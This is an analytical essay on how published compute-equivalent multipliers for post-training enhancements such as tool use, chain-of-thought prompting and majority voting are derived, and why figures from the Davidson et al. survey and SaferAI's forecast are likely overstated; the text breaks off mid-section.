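# How reliable are published estimates of the gains from post-training enhancements?

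## What does it mean to say that an enhancement is worth ten times more training compute?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pre-training, a long run that is the main part of building one, computers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge body of text well. The arithmetic in that run makes up most of the model's training compute. Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the total when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

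A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its initial training, at a small fraction of what that training cost. For example, users can give the model a calculator, show it solved examples, or ask it for several answers and keep the best one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and expressed the benefit of each as a multiple of training compute. Most of the multiples were above 5, and some were above 20. Policy writers have since adopted the unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, suggests that regulators could add a safety buffer in "equivalent pre-training compute" to allow for enhancements still unknown.

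What counts as a post-training enhancement is a matter of choice. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos include a technique if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the cost of the original training and it raises inference compute no more than a hundredfold. They call these limits "very arbitrary". Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and it grows with longer reasoning, more attempts and more calls to the model.

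### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five types.

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, among other tools.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model then writes out its own steps before it answers.
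- Scaffolding enhancements put a program, the scaffold, around the model. AutoGPT has the model GPT-4 draw up sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop.
- Solution choice enhancements produce several answers and select one. Under majority voting, a model that answers "5" fifty times and "4" twenty times submits "5".
- Data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. For Minerva, a mathematical version of Google's model PaLM, researchers cleaned scientific papers in a way that kept the symbols and formatting that standard cleaning often removes.

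The types overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate solutions and choose among them.

Some of these techniques give the model something it lacked, such as the result of a web search, while others mainly draw out abilities it already had. Drawing out existing abilities is called elicitation, and it involves choosing the prompt format, examples and sampling settings, and reading the model's answers correctly. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes all of post-training in these terms. The baseline, which is the model without the enhancement, needs elicitation too. If it scores below its real ability, any enhancement looks better than it is.

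### Why compute is the unit

Researchers measure these gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. Benchmarks use different scales. Some report accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, while others report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Even when two benchmarks both use percentages, a gain of ten points on competition mathematics problems may reflect a much larger or smaller advance than the same gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The size of the advance can also vary within one test, since a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining errors, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth.

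Training compute offered a way around this. Within a family of similar models, scores tend to rise fairly regularly with training compute, a relation called the family's scaling curve. A researcher can use that curve to convert a score on any benchmark into the compute that a plain model would need to reach it. More compute also tends to improve performance on many kinds of task, so it is a reasonable stand-in for general capability.

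Enhancements often improve a narrower range of tasks than extra training compute does. A calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, so a multiple of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark does not make it as useful as five times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The link between pre-training compute and capability has also been breaking down, Epoch AI reports, as developers rely more on other methods, including training for reasoning after pre-training.

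### The definition

The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a benchmark score as much as the enhancement does. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a plain model with training compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model with the same training compute and measure the new score, p\*.
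3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to score p\*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

A CEG of 1 means no gain, and a value below 1 means that the enhancement lowered performance. The definition assumes that every model is trained compute-optimally, with compute divided between model size and quantity of data in the best way, so that C is the least compute that could have produced the score p. Real model families often are not trained this way.

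The CEG leaves out inference compute. If a technique has the model generate a hundred answers to a question and picks one, answering takes roughly a hundred times as much compute, but the CEG is the same as if it took no extra. Davidson and colleagues list this increase separately, next to the one-time cost of fine-tuning.

Steps one and two are ordinary measurements, but step three is difficult because usually no plain model has exactly the right score.

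### Lower bounds and point estimates

One way to handle step three is to find only a lower bound for C′. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, each on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the compute used for each size is proportional to its number of parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion parameters did without them. The larger version used 26 times as much training compute, so C′ must be higher still, and Davidson and colleagues record a CEG above 26.

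This method needs no curve, only the assumption that more compute means a higher score. But the size of the bound depends heavily on which models the researchers had. The PaLM models in the survey had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so a comparison within that family can only give a bound of about 8, 9 or 67, whatever the technique. The bounds for chain-of-thought prompting, "above 9" on one test and "above 67" on another, are therefore ratios between the sizes of Google's models.

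The bound can also fail if the larger plain model is undertrained, meaning it saw too little data for its size. A better-trained model could then have reached the enhanced score with less compute, so the true CEG may be lower than the bound. Lifland and colleagues call the result of such a comparison a "soft lower bound", which seems apt.

The other way is to fit a scaling curve to the scores of several plain models and estimate the training compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced score. This gives a point estimate. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on GPQA diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The enhanced model was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and the baseline was GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On the fitted curve, a plain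 model would need about nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1. Nobody trained that plain model, and Epoch AI notes that training one would be impossible for very large multiples because not enough text exists.

A point estimate gives a specific number, while the other method gives only a limit. A point estimate can also reflect a gain too small to make a model outperform the next larger one, but any error in the curve carries over into the estimate.

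### The formula, and an invented example

Scores cannot rise for ever, which is why a sigmoid, flat at the bottom and top, is a natural shape for the curve. Over a short stretch in the middle, a straight line against the logarithm of compute comes close to it, and Lifland and colleagues use such a line as a local approximation. On that line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Call that number b, the slope, and call the enhancement's gain g. The score of a plain model is then a + b × log₁₀(C), where a is a constant. To gain g points, log₁₀(C) must rise by g/b, and so

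CEG = 10^(g/b)

The CEG is 10 raised to an exponent, which is the score gain from the enhancement divided by the score gain from ten times more training compute. If the two plain models differ in compute by a factor other than ten, that factor replaces the 10, and the divisor is the difference between their scores. In one of Davidson and colleagues' estimates, the two models were about 200 times apart in compute and 20 points apart in score, so an enhancement worth 8 points had a CEG of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

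In an invented example, a plain model scores 40 and one trained with ten times the compute scores 55, so the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. The enhancement lifts the first model to 52, a gain of 12 points, so the CEG is 10^(12/15), or about 6.3. The table shows the same calculation with slightly different scores.

| Plain model | Plain model, 10× compute | Enhanced model | CEG |
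|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 52 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 58 | 49 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 52 | 55 | 18 |
| 40 | 47.5 | 52 | 40 |

In the second and third rows, two of the scores have moved by three points each. That is an ordinary amount of noise, since on a test of 200 questions the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50 a standard error of about 3.5 points. Yet these small changes are enough to make the CEG range from 3 to 18.

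The last row changes only the slope, from 15 points to 7.5. The enhancement still adds 12 points, but its CEG rises from 6.3 to about 40, because halving the slope squares the multiplier. Both the gain and the slope are differences between noisy scores, and the formula puts their ratio in an exponent, so a modest error in either can cause a large error in the published multiple, especially when the slope is small. As the slope approaches zero, the CEG grows without limit, even if the gain stays the same. Davidson and colleagues and Lifland and colleagues both warn that a very high CEG may show only that extra compute does little for that benchmark.

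Some published figures come from the same formula. For LATS, a scaffold that searches over many possible courses of action, Davidson and colleagues divided a gain of 39 points by a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute. They got 2.6, which corresponds to a CEG of 10^2.6, or about 400. They estimated the slope from two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed, and they describe the result as very uncertain.

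### One benchmark, one scale

An enhancement's CEG depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Toolformer's CEG was above 20 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, above 7 on question answering, and about 1 on translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

The CEG can also depend on the scale of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, usually helps large models more than small ones. When the gain varies with scale, two definitions of the CEG give different values. The first is how much more training compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one, and the second is how much less the enhanced model would need to match the plain one. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition and acknowledge that the second is just as valid.

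The two definitions give different results for the invented model if the enhancement adds 12 points at the model's own scale but only 4 at a tenth of the compute. The plain model scores 25 at a tenth of the compute and 40 at full compute, so the enhanced model scores 29 and 52, a rise of 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. The enhanced model can therefore score 40 with about 30% of full compute. This reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10^(12/23), or 3.3, while the first definition still gives 6.3. The two definitions would agree if the enhancement added 12 points at both scales.

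In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a real case where the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on scale, though it concerns pre-training methods. They define the CEG as compute saved and treat it as a function of compute, so it is a single multiplier only at a fixed scale. They trained small LSTMs, an older type of network, and small Transformers, the type behind modern language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Where a model's performance stops improving altogether, the CEG may be undefined, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

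Multiplying the CEGs of separate techniques can overstate their combined gain. The product of the individual gains between Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM and their modern Transformer was 21.7, but they measured a gain of only 7.9 when they made all the changes together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the same is true of post-training enhancements when several serve the same task, but they found too few studies that report both individual and combined results to check.

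## Where do the published multipliers come from?

Most of the multipliers in circulation come from a single survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023. For each technique, they combined benchmark scores from one paper, usually the one that introduced the technique, with estimates of the compute used to train each model. They ran no experiments themselves, so most of the survey's CEGs are based on measurements by the technique's developers, on benchmarks the developers chose.

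The survey's summary table has 16 rows. Two of them, for the scaffolds Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, have no CEG because there was too little data to calculate one. The table below gives the other 14. Davidson and colleagues refer to 13 estimates, which matches if the two Minerva rows count as one.

| Technique | What it adds | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple) |
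|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning to call a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval | Lookup of stored text similar to the text being predicted | over 43 on one text-prediction dataset | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE | 0 | 5 to 50 |
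| Chain of thought | Written reasoning before the answer | over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| LATS | Search over possible actions | over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | 0 | 80 |
| Verification | A second model that rates 100 candidate solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process feedback | Human ratings of each reasoning step, used to train the verifier | about 8 on a mathematics test | 0.001% | 1 |
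| AlphaCode selection | Six techniques for choosing among candidate programs | about 6 on a coding test | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Minerva | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on two easier science and mathematics tests, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | 1 |
| Minerva with voting | The same, plus majority voting | over 6 on the easier tests, over 2,000 on the harder ones | 10% | over 16 and over 64 |
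| Orca | Fine-tuning of a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-generated data | Fine-tuning on the model's own coding solutions, after an automatic check | over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings | over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on three language tests, none on many others | 0.31% | 1 |

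The estimates of what each enhancement requires include compute but not people's time. Process feedback is listed at only 0.001% of training compute, but it also needed human judgements on 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds a step, that is about 1,100 hours of work.

### What the figures compare

Most of the figures preceded by "over" are lower bounds, so they are ratios between model sizes. The 43 for retrieval is 7.5 billion parameters divided by 172 million, and the 22 for self-generated data is 2.7 billion divided by 125 million.

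Other figures were derived less directly. The 13 for WebGPT comes from comparing versions of WebGPT that had all learned to browse. Eight times as many human demonstrations improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters did. This is evidence about the value of extra demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much GPT-3 gains from a web browser, which is what a reader would probably take the 13 to mean.

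The figure for Orca comes from comparing that 13-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT, whose training compute Davidson and colleagues had to guess. They reasoned that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is about 10.

Both figures in the thousands are larger than the compute ratio between any two models compared in the source papers. Minerva was compared with PaLM, whose largest model used 67 times as much compute as its smallest. The GPT-3 models in the InstructGPT comparison spanned a factor of about 130 in compute. To get the figure of more than 2,000 for Minerva with voting, Davidson and colleagues drew a straight line through PaLM's scores and extended it well past the largest model. The result is a point estimate rather than a lower bound, so the word "over" is out of place. The same line gave 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition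 problems. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these results "seem implausibly high".

For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues multiplied two gains to get 3,900. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and reinforcement learning from human ratings then improved it more than a 130-fold increase would have. A footnote to the same passage instead gives 4 × 130 = 520, without explaining the 4. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure "overly optimistic", because it records how often people prefer the model's answers, which is what the training aimed to increase.

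The survey also gives two versions of the Minerva result. In the discussion, Minerva with voting has a CEG of 30 on "STEM benchmarks" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The detailed table gives 6 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 12 for the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The 30 cannot be an average of these figures because it is higher than both. The table's figures are better to quote because readers can at least see how they were derived.

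### How a comparison became a CEG

Davidson and colleagues set out their procedure in an appendix. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a paper that tests an enhancement on one or more benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, find every pair made up of a smaller enhanced model and a larger plain one. If possible, the enhanced model should score higher, and the two should share an architecture and a training method.
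3. Divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's for a lower bound, or for a rough point estimate if the enhanced model fell only slightly short. Where plain models exist at three or more scales, a scaling curve can supply the estimate.
4. Keep the highest CEG among the pairs, unless there is a specific reason to reject some of them.
5. Report the tasks that seem "most representative of the actual gains".

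Davidson and colleagues rejected some pairs for reasons that make their estimates more careful. When a paper had several plain baselines, they used the best one, which lowers the CEG. When they wanted to measure the effect of one technique, they discarded pairs in which the model also had another.

Keeping the highest value makes sense if the scores are exact. When an enhanced model beats one plain model with 9 times its compute and another with 26 times, both comparisons are valid and 26 is the tighter bound. But benchmark scores are noisy, and the pair with the highest ratio is the most likely to have benefited from the noise. Suppose the true CEG is 5 and each pair gives an independent estimate, typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The highest of three such estimates will be about 9 on average, and the highest of five about 11.

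The enhanced models may also differ in size from pair to pair. If a technique helps some sizes more than others, the rule tends to select the size it helped most. On C4, a large collection of web text, retrieval had a CEG of 8 for a model with 172 million parameters and 17 for one with 425 million, so the value for C4 under the rule is 17.

Step five then allows a choice among benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues excluded tests graded by a language model and tests of fairness or safety, and otherwise used their own judgement of what was representative. The CEG of 43 for retrieval is the best result from four datasets, and on two of the others retrieval made almost no difference. Few-shot prompting had a CEG of 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two question-answering tests. The summary table notes in both cases that the gain was lower on other tests, but people tend to leave such notes out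 when they quote the number.

They did not always choose the larger figure. The table lists chain of thought as "over 9", although one letter-joining task gave more than 67. It lists WebGPT as 13, although a comparison on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, gave more than 220. They left out that figure because the model in that comparison also generated several answers and submitted the best.

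However, they did not follow the procedure in every case. Step three requires plain models at three scales before fitting a curve, but they got the figure of about 8 for process feedback by fitting a line to models at only two scales.

### Whether the errors average out

Davidson and colleagues are frank about much of this. They write that they "don't have high confidence in each individual CEG estimate". They point out that researchers may choose benchmarks that flatter their method, and are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the method look good. Many of the models were not trained compute-optimally. Two of the 13 estimates, those for Toolformer and Orca, compare models from different families. (LATS is arguably a third, since its figure comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.)

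They defend the estimates as still informative when taken together. They conclude that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training.

Averaging reduces errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If each of 13 estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their average on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. But if all 13 are also three times too high for a shared reason, averaging doesn't remove that error. A true typical CEG of 5 would come out at around 15, and the close agreement among averages would make the wrong number look reliable.

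The survey's errors go in both directions. A lower bound may be far below the true value, and a figure from a small model may understate the gain for a larger one, because some techniques help large models more. But favourable benchmarks, undertrained comparison models and the rule of keeping the highest value all tend to push the estimates up. These biases affect many rows at once, so the case for relying on the aggregate is weaker than it sounds.

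This matters more for some claims than for others. If Minerva counts as 67, all 13 estimates are above 5. Dividing them all by three leaves seven above 5, so it would still be true, but only narrowly, that most enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Dividing by five leaves only five above that line. The claim of one or two orders of magnitude has much less room for error, because dividing by three leaves only three estimates above 10.

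Even the short summaries of the result differ. The abstract gives no upper limit, while the web summary by Davidson and colleagues gives "5 to 20x" under the title and "between 5x and 30x" in the key results.

### From single benchmarks to an "average task"

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model becomes as people find new ways to enhance it. They needed a trend over time that did not depend on any one benchmark, and they built it largely from the survey's figures. They added some techniques and calculated CEGs for them from published papers. For example, majority voting alone had a CEG between 1.4 and 2 on five tests. They ran no experiments either, and describe the write-up as context for future experiments.

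Their main change was to adjust each figure to an "average task". The five kinds of task they considered most important were question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding and mixed collections of benchmarks. As a rough guide, a technique that helps with two of the five keeps two-fifths of its original CEG. For example, they estimated WebGPT's CEG at 20 for question answering, and so at 8 for the average task. Most of the other adjustments were looser judgements.

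| Technique | Survey | "Average task" |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 | 7 |
| WebGPT | over 13 | 8 |
| Retrieval | over 43 | 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 | 26 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 | 3 |
| LATS | over 10 | 20 |
| Verification | over 26 | 20 |
| Process feedback | about 8 | 5 |
| AlphaCode selection | about 6 | 3 |
| Orca | about 10 | 10 |
| Self-generated data | over 22 | 5 |
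| InstructGPT | over 3,900 | 30 |

The median of these twelve figures falls from 16.5 to 7.5. Lifland and colleagues gave chain of thought a 3, as a compromise between the survey's 9 and values of around 1.5 from newer models with better training. They raised the figure for LATS because they calculated about 20 on HumanEval and about 400 on a question-answering test, and chose the lower one. They kept 26 for few-shot prompting, even though they found values between 1 and 2 on six other tasks and above 200 on two.

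The two-fifths rule overstates the gains from narrow techniques. A CEG is a multiplier, so it makes more sense to average on a logarithmic scale, with a CEG of 1 for any task the technique doesn't help. A technique with a CEG of 20 on two kinds of task and 1 on the other three then averages 20^(2/5), or about 3.3. By this method, WebGPT's CEG of 8 is still more than twice what it should be.

### Adding the techniques together

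To combine techniques of the same type, Lifland and colleagues gave each one a "composability" value, an exponent that determines how much of its CEG remains once earlier techniques are in use. With a value of 1, the two CEGs multiply in full, and with a value of 0, the weaker technique adds nothing. They gave chain of thought a value of 0.5, which reduces its CEG from 3 to 3^0.5, or about 1.7. Multiplying this by the CEG of 26 for few-shot prompting gives 45 for prompting as a whole.

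They then ranked the totals for the five types from highest to lowest (T₁ to T₅) and combined them with a constant M, which they set at 0.6 and call arbitrary:

Total CEG = T₁ × T₂^M × T₃^(M²) × T₄^(M³) × T₅^(M⁴)

By October 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools, which together give a CEG of about 45,000. They consider values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and these give combined totals from about 1,200 to about 2.4 million. They also argue that no set of enhancements could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the CEG on that task to less than 10,000. Their combined total is for an average task rather than competitive programming, but this limit suggests that the formula overestimates the gain from combining enhancements.

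The total for data enhancements also seems wrong. It rises from 30 to 134 at the entry for self-generated data, which has a composability of 0 and should have added nothing. The write-up mentions Minerva elsewhere, but the table has no row for it, so perhaps that row was dropped. Without the jump, the data total would be about 38 and the combined CEG about 19,000.

Lifland and colleagues focused more on the total's growth than its size, and estimated that it grows by about one order of magnitude a year. Across the values of M they consider defensible, the rate ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 4 to 40. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Spending on inference compute was rising over the same period, which inflates the trend, while any enhancements missing from their list would make the estimate too low. They expected these two effects to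 roughly cancel, but had no data to check.

By the end of the project, they had lost some confidence in the CEG itself. They tentatively recommend that future work focus on trends in raw performance, especially over long periods. A researcher would keep the base model fixed, add enhancements as they appear, and record the scores on benchmarks that matter for the risk in question. This would avoid having to convert performance into compute or guess about composability.

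### Who relies on the survey

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad review of the evidence for policymakers, cites a "review of 16 enhancement methods". According to the report, these methods generally require less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training and improve capabilities about as much as 5 times more pre-training would. The description matches the survey by Davidson and colleagues, whose table has 16 rows, although two of those rows have no value for compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and two concern the same model.

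The passage cautiously restates "more than 5 for most" as "approximately" 5, but it generously describes scores on selected benchmarks as "capabilities". It contains no new measurements of the multiplier. The report's successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), notes in its update on recent progress that many developers now scale up inference compute, but gives no multiplier for the gain.

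*Training Compute Thresholds* uses the survey by Davidson and colleagues to support two claims that are somewhat at odds. It proposes a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future enhancements, and it argues that enhancements are unlikely to raise a model to the level of one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The survey does report gains that large on particular benchmarks. The second claim may well be right for general capability, but Davidson and colleagues did not measure that.

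The link to company safety frameworks is looser. In these documents, AI developers set out when they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes Anthropic's rule at the time, under which full testing began after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of fine-tuning. The six-month condition is based on time, so it doesn't require an estimate of the gain from an enhancement.

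Anthropic's 2023 policy also had some influence on Davidson and colleagues, who cited it as an existing example when they recommended a safety buffer. Under that policy, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

Other companies give less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks on how they account for post-training enhancements, and one company's framework scored 25%. The company had written that it prepares models for testing with the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use. The graders wanted to know how it accounts for differences between models, because reasoning models can often gain more from extra inference compute.

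Among forecasts, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the survey for the types of enhancement but uses an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements improve efficiency threefold each year. Including this estimate alongside growth in training compute and better training algorithms raises the growth of effective compute from more than 10 times a year to more than 30. Over the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, enhancements would have multiplied effective compute by a further factor of about 20.

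Anthropic's rate of threefold a year is below the low end of SaferAI's range, which is about fourfold. Over three years, Anthropic's rate compounds to a factor of 27, compared with 1,000 for SaferAI's central estimate of tenfold a year. The forecast contains no measurements that could show which rate is more accurate. Epoch AI's later estimate for reasoning models uses benchmark scores from outside the survey, but it covers a technique that the survey did not.

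## Do the multipliers survive a better comparison with training compute?

A CEG compares the points an enhancement adds with the points extra training compute adds. The developers of a technique usually measure its gain fairly carefully, because that is the result they are publishing. The estimate of the gain from extra compute tends to come from whatever larger models already existed. If those models perform poorly for their training compute, the CEG comes out too high, even when the enhancement's gain is real.

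Fitted curves have this problem, as the earlier example with the halved slope showed, and so do lower bounds. The same invented model scores 40 and gains 15 points from a tenfold increase in compute and 12 points from the enhancement, so its true CEG is 6.3. Suppose the only larger plain model had nine times the compute. If its developers trained it well, it scores 54, which is above the enhanced model's 52, and the survey's procedure doesn't give a bound of 9. If they trained it poorly and it scores three points lower, at 51, the enhanced model beats it and the procedure gives a false CEG of "over 9".

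### Undertrained comparison models

Developers can spend training compute on more parameters or on more text. In one of their cost estimates, Davidson and colleagues balance the two with a rule of thumb that the best number of tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. They also make the usual assumption of six operations per parameter per token. Together, these imply about 24 tokens per parameter.

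The survey's footnotes contain enough detail to check several model families against that figure.

| Plain models compared (parameters) | Technique | Tokens per parameter, smaller model | Tokens per parameter, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 and 540 billion | Chain of thought | 13 | 1.4 |
| PaLM, 8 and 540 billion | Minerva | 98 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 and 175 billion | Few-shot prompting, verification | 45 | 1.7 |
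| Retrieval baselines, 172 million and 7.5 billion | Retrieval | 2,400 | 56 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million and 2.7 billion | Self-generated data | 1,700 | 78 |
| AlphaCode, 300 million and 1 billion | AlphaCode selection | 1,250 | 540 |

The largest PaLM and GPT-3 models were trained on less than a tenth of the text the rule recommends for their size. Seven of the survey's 13 estimates depend on one of those two models. They are the estimates for Toolformer, WebGPT, few-shot prompting, chain of thought, verification, Minerva and InstructGPT. Undertraining raises the CEG for these seven.

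In the bottom three rows of the table, the bias is in the opposite direction. The small models there were trained on far more text than the rule recommends, so a better-balanced model could have reached the same score with less compute. The true ratio between the two models is then larger than the recorded one, and the CEG is too low. Davidson and colleagues mention this reverse case in a footnote about PaLM. Because the bias lowers the CEG in these rows, undertraining can't explain the 43 for retrieval or the 22 for self-generated data, though those figures may have other problems.

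The rule can't show how many benchmark points PaLM lost, so it doesn't yield a corrected CEG. Getting one requires measuring the same technique on a different family of models, which Davidson and colleagues did once, for chain of thought.

### Chain of thought on a second family

The survey's main estimate for chain of thought comes from PaLM. On two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, chain of thought raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, which is why the survey puts the CEG at about 9. Davidson and colleagues state that this is an overestimate because PaLM was undertrained, and an appendix contains a second estimate from newer models.

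The data come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They tested models of various sizes from the AI company Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without written reasoning. They were studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, and the accuracy scores were a by-product.

To get a CEG, Davidson and colleagues took the plain scores of the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters and drew a line between them, with size on a logarithmic scale. They then found the point on the line that matched the 52-billion model's score with chain of thought, and divided that size by 52 billion. Since the two sizes differ by a factor of 3.4, the calculation amounts to

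CEG = 3.4^(gain from chain of thought / gain from the larger model)

| Task | CEG of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.2 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 2 |
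| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.05 |

Seven of the values lie between 1.2 and 2. By the formula, a CEG of 1.2 means that chain of thought added about 15% as many points as the larger model did, and a CEG of 1.7 means about 44%. That is a useful gain from a change to the prompt, but it is far from equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute.

The 0.05 for AQuA is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The plain 175-billion-parameter model scored lower on that task than the plain 52-billion one, so the line slopes downwards, and following it to a higher score leads to a smaller model, with about 2.6 billion parameters. Taken literally, the result would mean that a plain model of that size does as well on algebra as the 52-billion model does when it writes out its reasoning. Yet chain of thought helped most on AQuA, where Lanham and colleagues report that it raised a 175-billion-parameter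 model's score from 28% to 43%.

The multiplier of 2 for HellaSwag is also doubtful. Lanham and colleagues report that chain of thought lowered the HellaSwag score of a similar 175-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points. So either the technique helped the 52-billion-parameter model on a task where it harms a larger one, or both differences in the formula were negative, which made their ratio positive. Both explanations give little reason to trust the multiplier. Without it, the range is 1.2 to 1.7.

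#### Two explanations

Davidson and colleagues offer two reasons for the drop from 9. The newer models were probably less undertrained than PaLM, and the new tasks, apart from AQuA, involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

The claim about training is an inference from dates. Lanham and colleagues give few details of pre-training, but their paper appeared well after developers had better estimates of how much text a large model needs. The claim is in some tension with another assumption in the same appendix. To convert model size into compute, Davidson and colleagues assume that the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models saw the same number of tokens, as in an earlier Anthropic paper. Compute-optimal training would have given the larger model more text, roughly in proportion to its size. The two models would then differ in compute by a factor of about 11 rather than 3.4, and every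 CEG in the table would have to be squared, which changes the range from 1.2–1.7 to 1.4–2.9. So either the newer family was also somewhat unbalanced, or the second estimate is a little too low, though it stays well below 9 in both cases.

There is better support for the claim about tasks, and it comes from PaLM itself. Every PaLM comparison involved the same undertrained models, but the CEG still varied from task to task. It reached 67 on a letter-joining task and about 9 on the two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about sports, and it was smaller on the other mathematics and common-sense tests. Since the training was identical, the tasks must account for that variation. (Whether chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic is a question about the choice of benchmarks, and later studies address it directly.)

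The seven usable tasks differ in content from PaLM's mathematics problems, and the models also differ in training, so we can't tell from these data how much of the drop is due to each. Separating the two would require a mathematics test on the newer family, but AQuA, the only one available, gives no meaningful CEG.

The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Lanham and colleagues used models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned with human feedback to act as helpful assistants, whereas PaLM was a plain language model. They prompted the model to think step by step, while the PaLM prompts contained several worked examples. Any of these differences could change the gain from written reasoning. Model size is a less likely cause, since the starting points had 52 and 62 billion parameters.

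The CEG of 9 therefore holds, at best, for a few tasks on PaLM, a model family trained on too little text. For general question answering with newer models, a CEG between 1 and 3 fits the evidence better. For mathematics, the survey has no estimate unaffected by PaLM's undertraining.

### Tests on which larger models do no better

On some benchmarks, the plain models don't improve with size at all, which is a more serious problem than undertraining. TruthfulQA is the clearest case, and two of the survey's larger multipliers come from it: over 220 for WebGPT combined with answer selection, and over 130 for InstructGPT.

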